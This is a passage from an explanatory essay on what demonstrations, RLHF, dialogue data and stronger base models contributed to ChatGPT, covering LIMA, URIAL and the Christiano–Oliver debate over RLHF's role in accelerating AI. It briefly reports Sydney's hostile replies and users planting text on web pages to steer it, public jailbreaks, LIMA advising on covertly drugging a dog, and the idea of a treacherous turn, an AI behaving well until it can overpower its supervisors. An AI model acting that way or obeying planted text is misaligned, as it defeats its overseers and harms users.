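People's preferences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less lopsided than the exam results. On 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT and the API, judges preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. In the InstructGPT study, judges preferred the model with added reinforcement learning to the supervised model 73.4% of the time, although both had the same base model. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the prompts and judges were different. But they suggest that for ordinary requests, a round of human feedback could please people about as much as the move from GPT-3.5, which failed a bar exam, to GPT-4, which passed it comfortably. Many requests, such as making an email more polite, are easy enough for either model to handle.

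### A thousand examples

If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to respond, a small number of good examples should be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 requests paired with answers, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote most of the others in the tone of a helpful assistant.

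"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed and tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in its original training, and that alignment then teaches it which format to use with people.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases. The researchers also examined 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated half as excellent and six as failures.

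Text-davinci-003 had been through reinforcement learning and LIMA had not, but they also had different base models, so the 65% does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. LIMA might have won because of LLaMA's original training, and the comparison does not show how it would have done with reinforcement learning as well. The comparison with Alpaca is better controlled because Alpaca used the same LLaMA model, fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. People tended to prefer LIMA. In further tests on a smaller model, increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold did not improve the answers, but a wider range of prompts and better-written example answers did.

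The test prompts may also have favored LIMA. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues admit that the groups had been in significant contact beforehand. They also found LIMA less robust than commercial products. A hostile prompt, or an unlucky choice of words by the model, often led to a weak answer. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests. In one unsafe response, it recommended a drug and gave the tablet sizes to a user who wanted to slip a barking dog something that would look natural.

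The experiment makes it plausible that most of OpenAI's step from GPT-3 to a model that follows instructions needed only demonstrations. It does not show that 1,000 demonstrations would have produced a chatbot fit for millions of users. Reliability matters more in a public product than in a preference test, where one bad answer in ten lowers a model's score by only a few points.

### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

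Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and left out fine-tuning altogether. They first measured how often a fine-tuned model and its base model would choose the same next token. They had the fine-tuned version of Llama 2, another Meta model, answer 1,000 requests. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token.

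The base model's first choice matched the fine-tuned model's token at 77.7% of positions, and that token was among the base model's top three choices at 92.2%. Most of the disagreements were over words that set the style of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they were most common near the beginning. In an answer about dog breeds, the base model would have supplied the smallest breed's name and weight on its own.

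Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the agreement is partly due to the method, which always has the base model continue text that the fine-tuned model has already started. Once an answer to the moon-landing request begins "A long time ago, some brave people flew", even a base model will continue writing about the moon. Without that opening, it might have begun with another request and never reached those words. In a 250-token answer, the remaining 7.8% of positions amount to about 20 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to pick. A few of them can determine whether the user gets an answer, a refusal or a list of further questions.

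The second part of the study avoids this problem, since the base model writes the whole answer. Lin and colleagues placed a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges before each request, 1,011 tokens in all. They called the method URIAL. GPT-4 then scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 200 harmful ones for safety. The averages were:

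| Base model | Request in a simple template | With URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The URIAL prompt closed most of the gap for the weakest base model, and all of it and slightly more for the other two. With the prompt, the largest model scored within 0.01 of gpt-3.5-turbo. A stronger base model evidently needs less help to behave like an assistant, which fits Schulman's remark that stronger models learn a behaviour from less data.

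Style may have influenced these scores. The three sample answers copied the courteous openings, numbered lists and closing summaries that Lin and colleagues had noticed in ChatGPT and GPT-4, the same two models that judged the answers. Human judges agreed with the models 87.8% of the time, so the result doesn't just reflect the models' own bias, although neat formatting can sway people too. The base models remained weak at code and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues said fine-tuning might still be necessary for both.

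Anthropic had built an assistant from a long prompt in 2021, so OpenAI could have considered doing the same. A company can hide the prompt from its users, so they only have to type their question. But URIAL's prompt would have filled half of the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once, leaving little room for a conversation, whereas fine-tuning doesn't use any of that space.

### Does fine-tuning add abilities?

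Imitation models also help test how much a change of style can improve a model. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned freely available base models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to reproduce it cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande and colleagues, examined these copies. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, imitation did not always give the desired results, and a model needed a strong base to get its facts right. The superficial alignment hypothesis would predict this, since examples of ChatGPT's manner can't supply knowledge that the base model lacks.

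Fine-tuning can even damage knowledge and skills a model already has. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which one set of supervised examples reduced a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on a broad test of knowledge from 42.5 to 30.3 and halved its score on code. In a small example from Lin and colleagues' own tests, the Mistral base model with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta, but the version that Mistral's developers had fine-tuned answered that it had not.

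Other results count against at least the strong form of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested it directly by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. The specialised models did far better at their tasks. If alignment only taught a model how to address people, the general examples should have brought out its mathematical ability just as well.

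A defender of the hypothesis could reply that worked solutions also teach a format. A model that already knows arithmetic may do better once it has learned to write out each step before giving a result, so the 1,000 mathematics examples may have brought out an ability that LIMA's examples had left unused. But this reply could explain almost any improvement. If every gain from fine-tuning counts as the release of a hidden ability, no experiment could contradict the hypothesis. It becomes testable only if its supporters specify in advance how the hidden ability should show itself, for example by predicting that a fixed prompt will produce the same score without fine-tuning.

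*The LALA Benchmark*, a test of literary and linguistic analysis published in October 2026, shows how hard it is to settle what human feedback added and what scale added. Two base models, Ministral 3 14B Base and DeepSeek V3 Base, answered all the questions, but human graders gave them only 2.5% and 2.7% of the available marks on the 222 questions shared by all the models. The fine-tuned versions scored far higher. The base models lost marks because their answers rarely contained the analysis the questions asked for.

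That could mean the base models couldn't do the analysis, or that they continued the prompt with something else, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing. The prompts and the limits on answer length also differed between the base and fine-tuned models, so the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They do show that the problem OpenAI set out to solve in 2021 still affected recent base models in 2026, and that a user who asks such a model a question in the ordinary way can get almost nothing of value, even though the model may be capable of a good answer.

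The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. A researcher may count anything the model can produce with the right prompt. To someone using ChatGPT in 2022, an ability was something the model did when asked, and fine-tuning had added many of those.

### What supervised examples contributed

Supervised examples probably made the largest difference a GPT-3 user would have noticed, because they turned a model that might continue a question into one that usually answered it. This effect is well established. In the InstructGPT study, training on demonstrations alone put the model well ahead of GPT-3, and LIMA reproduced the effect on another company's base model with a thirteenth as many prompts.

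URIAL shows that a prompt can sometimes replace training on demonstrations. That weakens the claim that demonstrations were strictly necessary, but the prompt consists largely of demonstrations, so a person still had to show the model what a good answer looked like.

### What reinforcement learning contributed

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning made people prefer the model's answers, but only weak evidence that it made the model more capable. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the supervised version when both used the same base model and the same judges compared them on the same prompts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because InstructGPT had also benefited from contractors' rankings and from practice on many more prompts, while the supervised model had only its demonstrations. Some of the gain could have come from the extra human judgement,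 which OpenAI might have used without reinforcement learning. WebGPT's best version, for instance, used its reward model only to choose among finished answers.

Schulman thought the essential part was repeatedly correcting the model's own output, and that reinforcement learning with PPO was one way to do it. He told Patel that someone who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have made "something decently close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, using the rounds of editing and retraining that he recommended instead.

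Schulman also credited human feedback with later progress. In the spring of 2024, Patel pointed out that the latest GPT-4 was about 100 Elo points ahead of the original. A lead that size means people would prefer the newer model's answer about 64% of the time. Schulman agreed that most of the gain came from post-training, his term for everything done after the base model is finished. He led OpenAI's post-training team and gave no breakdown, but he was comparing versions of a product he knew firsthand. His estimate suggests that the first round of human feedback had left a lot of room for improvement.

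### What dialogue data contributed

The best experiment on dialogue data is a small one from the LIMA project. None of the 1,000 original training examples was a conversation, yet the model could refer back to earlier messages. It was unreliable, though, and in six of ten test conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations to the training data, ten they wrote themselves and twenty adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the model again from the start.

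The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The researchers also compared whole conversations and found the new model significantly better in seven and level in three. Everything else about the training was the same, so the 30 conversations almost certainly caused the improvement, though its size is uncertain because there were only ten test conversations. At OpenAI, about 30 examples similarly stopped the chat model from claiming that it could send emails.

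Fedus's statement that conversational data had a big positive impact on ChatGPT therefore has some independent support. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT's advantage over text-davinci-003 this data explains. Schulman told Patel that putting a "chat wrapper" on text-davinci-003, meaning software that presents it as a chatbot, would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. The older model was less accurate about facts and about its own limitations. Dialogue data may have helped with both, because trainers had a clearer idea of how an assistant should behave. But the two models came from separate projects with different training data, and Schulman was recalling impressions, not test results.

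### What the stronger base model contributed

All three kinds of training worked on abilities that came largely from the base model. Three findings support this: GPT-4's exam scores barely changed when OpenAI fine-tuned it, text-davinci-002 improved on text-davinci-001, and URIAL worked better on stronger models. GPT-3.5 very probably supplied most of ChatGPT's knowledge and its skill with code.

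It is much less certain how much GPT-3.5 contributed to the difference that users noticed. A ChatGPT built on GPT-3 would have answered questions, held a conversation and written passable birthday poems, but it would have made more mistakes with programs and homework. Judges' fairly modest preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 suggests that many people would have been satisfied with the GPT-3 version for much of what they asked. It would have given more reason to leave to people who came for help with code and could see at once whether a program ran.

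## The dispute over whether alignment research made ChatGPT possible

RLHF came from researchers who wanted to keep powerful AI systems from acting against people's wishes. If ChatGPT could not have existed without their work, they also helped start a commercial race that some of them consider dangerous. Safety researchers were arguing about this within two months of the launch. The answer depends on what would have happened if OpenAI's alignment team had never done its early work.

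In 2024, Patel asked Schulman the narrower question of whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to the public. "Not exactly", Schulman said, but someone could have come close by retraining GPT-3.5 on edited outputs or by adding a chat wrapper to text-davinci-003. He said the retraining would have taken several rounds of "non-trivial" work, because one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough.

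Neither example describes what would have happened without the alignment team. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so a chatbot made from it would still have relied on the team's method, even without Schulman's chat project. The editing route avoids reinforcement learning, but people still correct the model's output over repeated rounds, a process that Schulman said "looks a bit more like RL".

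### Christiano's reasons

Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early work, addressed the larger question in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. He was defending his own record. He had also left OpenAI at the start of 2021, so he knew more about the method's origins than about how ChatGPT was made.

Christiano's reasoning went back to 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to act in ways they judged well. He expected simple versions to run into problems, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well only until it could overpower its supervisors, which researchers call a treacherous turn. He had ideas for dealing with these problems, but before 2017 most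 machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper flaws. He worked on RLHF partly to get people working on the fixes.

At OpenAI, Christiano considered starting with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. The 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots followed. Christiano planned a language-model version for the first half of 2018, but a mid-2017 prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on text in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for a product. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it to one. By then the alignment team had contributed a good deal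 of software and experience as well as an idea.

Christiano thought RLHF helped alignment mainly by letting researchers study a basic solution instead of speculating about one. He argued that much of the earlier alignment work addressed problems that RLHF already solves, and was necessary only if RLHF needed impossibly large amounts of human feedback. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, use the same ingredients as RLHF. He also rejected the objection that RLHF hides problems by removing their visible symptoms, because researchers who want to study those problems can still train models without RLHF or with deliberately weak supervision.

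He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix many obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought companies would have adopted it for their own reasons by then. He also doubted that holding back useful methods would improve safety, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly when they discovered their mistake.

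In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not one of the top ten. He estimated his effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress over the period. Three-tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which matches his estimate that he had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

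### The case that human feedback was decisive

Christiano's main critic in the comments on the post, whom the footnote calls Oliver, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so it deserved most of the credit for that success. He did not accept that someone else would soon have done the same. In the year and a half he counted between the two releases, he said, the only capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its people had come from OpenAI.

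Oliver had the history partly wrong. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a stronger base model than GPT-3, as Christiano pointed out. It also came out nearly two and a half years after the GPT-3 API opened. That longer gap helps Oliver's argument, because it makes it harder to believe that a similar chatbot was about to appear anyway.

Christiano replied that he had seen comparisons of text-davinci-002, trained by imitation, with text-davinci-003, trained with PPO, the pair of models closest to a direct test. He thought the comparisons showed "real but modest effects". He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to its users and made it easy to access, and that the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He believed supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

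Other commenters disagreed, based on their own experience. One thought journalists and investors would have been just as excited by a free, convenient chatbot that OpenAI had built with imitation and clever prompts. Another had run small Turing tests (trials of whether a machine can pass for a person) on text-davinci-002, with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out, though he acknowledged that he might have prompted the older model badly. A third found ChatGPT about equal to text-davinci-003, "though much more annoying and with a worse interface". These were skilled users who could get the models to hold a conversation in the Playground, so their impressions are better evidence about the models than about why ChatGPT appealed to everyone else.

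### The next best method

Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well depends on what counts as imitation. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 partly on model-written answers that contractors had given the top score. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that this is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, people score them, the model learns to imitate the best, and the cycle repeats. Another commenter found this an odd use of the term.

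If training on highly rated answers counts as RLHF, then text-davinci-002 already had some of its benefit, and comparing it with text-davinci-003 understates what human feedback contributed. Schulman's repeated editing could also be counted either way. Human feedback did considerably better than imitation of human-written answers alone. Raters preferred InstructGPT to its supervised version 73.4% of the time, a lead of about 175 Elo points, which is hard to describe as "nearly as well". Christiano's position is much stronger if the alternative to PPO can include people rating a model's outputs, though the alignment team also contributed to that alternative.

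Average quality may also be the wrong measure. One commenter guessed that RLHF and supervised fine-tuning differ only modestly in how often they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well a model avoids bad answers.

Oliver thought Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, was a test of this. Sydney had become notorious for hostile replies, and Gwern, a writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Oliver wrote, RLHF made the difference in whether a company could sell a chatbot. He offered to bet that further supervised training alone would leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

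Even apart from its reliance on a guess, the test is poor because a chatbot's wild behaviour is weak evidence that its developers left out RLHF. A commenter who accepted Gwern's account thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and the early LaMDA did not, though neither had gone through RLHF. Sydney also read web pages, where some users were trying to plant text to steer it. According to Schulman's account to Patel, the early GPT-4 models whose "unhinged outputs" kept OpenAI from releasing them had come from the company's main reinforcement-learning effort.

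### From ten billion dollars to a number of weeks

Oliver estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano called the figure unreasonable and asked to see the calculation.

In the exchange that followed, Oliver guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. He supposed that investment varied by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount, which he thought was about right for the most successful AI product so far. After reading UBS's estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half, though UBS's figure may have been much too high.

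Another commenter thought the totals were too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, at $900,000 per employee including equipment, each would be paying for about 55,000 people out of a workforce of roughly 100,000 to 200,000.

Christiano's first objection was that one could make similar claims for GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and much else, and that together the claims would add up to far more than the total variation. He later partly answered this himself. When causes are independent, their variances add up, not their sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, its variance is 100², or 10,000. A hundred independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion would account for all of that variance, since 100 × 10² is also 10,000. An effect of $10 billion is therefore not absurdly large for a single event. Someone else pointed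 out that the effects of removing each cause can add up to more than the total even in principle. For example, if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, the company would not exist if either one were removed.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Oliver was counting investment, he said he would probably accept the $10 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. They then translated it into how much sooner the world would get artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work:

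| What someone removes from history | Whose estimate | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A 2–5% increase in AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks, or less than 1 if the increase lasts a single year |
| The ChatGPT release | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | Oliver | 8–16 weeks |

Oliver's figure was higher because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. He had also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Nobody can check these figures, and both men presented them as guesses. But the exchange showed that two people who had seemed to disagree about whether RLHF had transformed the industry differed by a few months at most over the date of AGI.

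### How soon others would have found the method

Christiano was confident that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, and thought Schulman's team would have done so or found "something else equally good". Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and in Christiano's view GPT-3's success would have drawn him to language models with or without RLHF.

Schulman's account supports the part about GPT-3, which he named as the reason he changed direction. But he told Manke that he took his method, RLHF, over from the safety team. As a reinforcement-learning specialist with a powerful language model and customers who complained about prompts, Schulman might well have tried rewarding good answers on his own, but his colleagues had already shown that it worked.

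Oliver was unimpressed by the example for a different reason. He thought Schulman cared about safety and would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's interest in an assistant that could help with his code fits Christiano's description better.

Oliver said better evidence would be RLHF teams at organisations without ties to Christiano's group. None of the best-known examples from before ChatGPT qualifies. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic. DeepMind trained Sparrow with human feedback, but its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving had moved there. Google's LaMDA team had more than enough computing power and data but used neither comparisons nor reinforcement learning. As far as the record shows, RLHF for language models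 spread from one small circle of people.

Other groups also trained models by imitation. FLAN and T0 were fine-tuned on instructions without OpenAI's human feedback. Their data suited customers' requests less well than contractors' demonstrations did, so a company that started from it would still have had to discover that it needed better examples. It would probably have done so within a few years, because developers were paying for GPT-3 and struggling to prompt it.

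Outsiders quickly saw the method's commercial value. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note that appeared soon after the InstructGPT paper, predicted that the method would be "a big deal" and recommended it even to people who cared only about capabilities, because a model with about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters had done as well as GPT-3. From early 2022, any well-funded laboratory had a published method and a reason to copy it. The alignment team's work must have made this happen sooner, probably by more than the few days that Christiano allowed for his own effect on AI as a whole. But a delay to one method need not delay the whole field by as much, because researchers can make progress elsewhere in the meantime.

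The value of the chat format may have been just as hard to recognize. *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026) quotes a 2026 recollection by Lenny Bogdonoff, who worked at OpenAI when ChatGPT came out. He called WebGPT the most influential project he had touched, because what he loosely called its "chat" interface later became the basis of ChatGPT. He said most of his colleagues at the time "didn't register its significance" compared with alternatives such as code completion. If the chat format was the idea that was hard to come by, that strengthens Christiano's argument that reinforcement learning mattered less. Alignment researchers would still have contributed, though, because Christiano was one of the two people who had suggested WebGPT.

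### An earlier race or a faster one

Christiano thought ChatGPT made its impact because the public had a badly outdated idea of what language models could do. He thought that gap would have closed anyway, "probably at the GPT-4 release", which came in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, the launch mostly brought attention and money forward by those 15 weeks. Oliver worried about a more lasting change, in which more companies would join the race and Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought the shock might make regulation easier, since big companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and a worried public might demand them.

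Suppose, as an invented example, that AI investment grows by 20% a year. If the launch brings that growth forward by 15 weeks, investment at any later date is about 5% higher than it would have been without the launch. If it instead raises growth to 25% a year, investment is about 23% higher after five years, and the difference keeps widening.

The events of early 2023 fit either account. Anthropic did not decide to release Claude until ChatGPT had appeared, and Google rushed to release Bard, so the launch clearly changed what rivals did. But both chatbots became available in the same month as GPT-4, which might have prompted their release even without ChatGPT.

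Christiano's fallback date is also more plausible if we suppose only that OpenAI kept ChatGPT to itself, since GPT-4 would still have arrived in March with its fine-tuning. If the alignment team had never worked on human feedback, OpenAI would have had no such training ready for GPT-4. It could have sold a base model to developers who knew how to prompt it, or tried to improve one by imitation, and the public might have gone on underestimating language models for some time after March.

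### Whether the research needed a product

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had achieved nothing for alignment if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm must be weighed against the benefits before concluding that the overall effect was negative.

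The reply is sound, but it applies to the downsides too. If a few years' head start was valuable for alignment research, it may also have been valuable to companies. Christiano's argument works only if the early years were worth more to researchers than to the industry. He

 said his team was doing the work before it was "a big deal commercially", when researchers could learn from it and few companies could profit. That was true of the team's work on Atari games and summaries, but no longer true by January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API.

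The benefits he listed came from research papers, software and practical experience, none of which required a public chatbot. He separated the research entirely from the launch, and said it was reasonable to regard the launch as "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

Releasing products did give OpenAI information that it could not get in the laboratory. Customers wrote most of the prompts for InstructGPT, and the public found jailbreaks that OpenAI's testers had missed. Schulman told Patel that repeated rounds of "deploying and collecting new data" were among the reasons GPT-4 had improved so much after its release. This is good evidence that a product helps a company train a better assistant, but much weaker evidence of progress on the difficulties that had worried Christiano in 2015. He warned against treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment.

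He also conceded that the head start had been worth less than he once hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to start working with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF had not gone well even with GPT-3. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on ideas that worked at a smaller scale. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

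Christiano thought the biggest argument that safety-minded researchers had done harm was that they had helped train large language models. Tom Brown, for instance, worked on both the 2017 paper and GPT-3. A reply elsewhere in the comments weakens this argument by noting that Google researchers with no special interest in alignment invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind these models, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on pretraining transformers to generate text was also unconnected to alignment.
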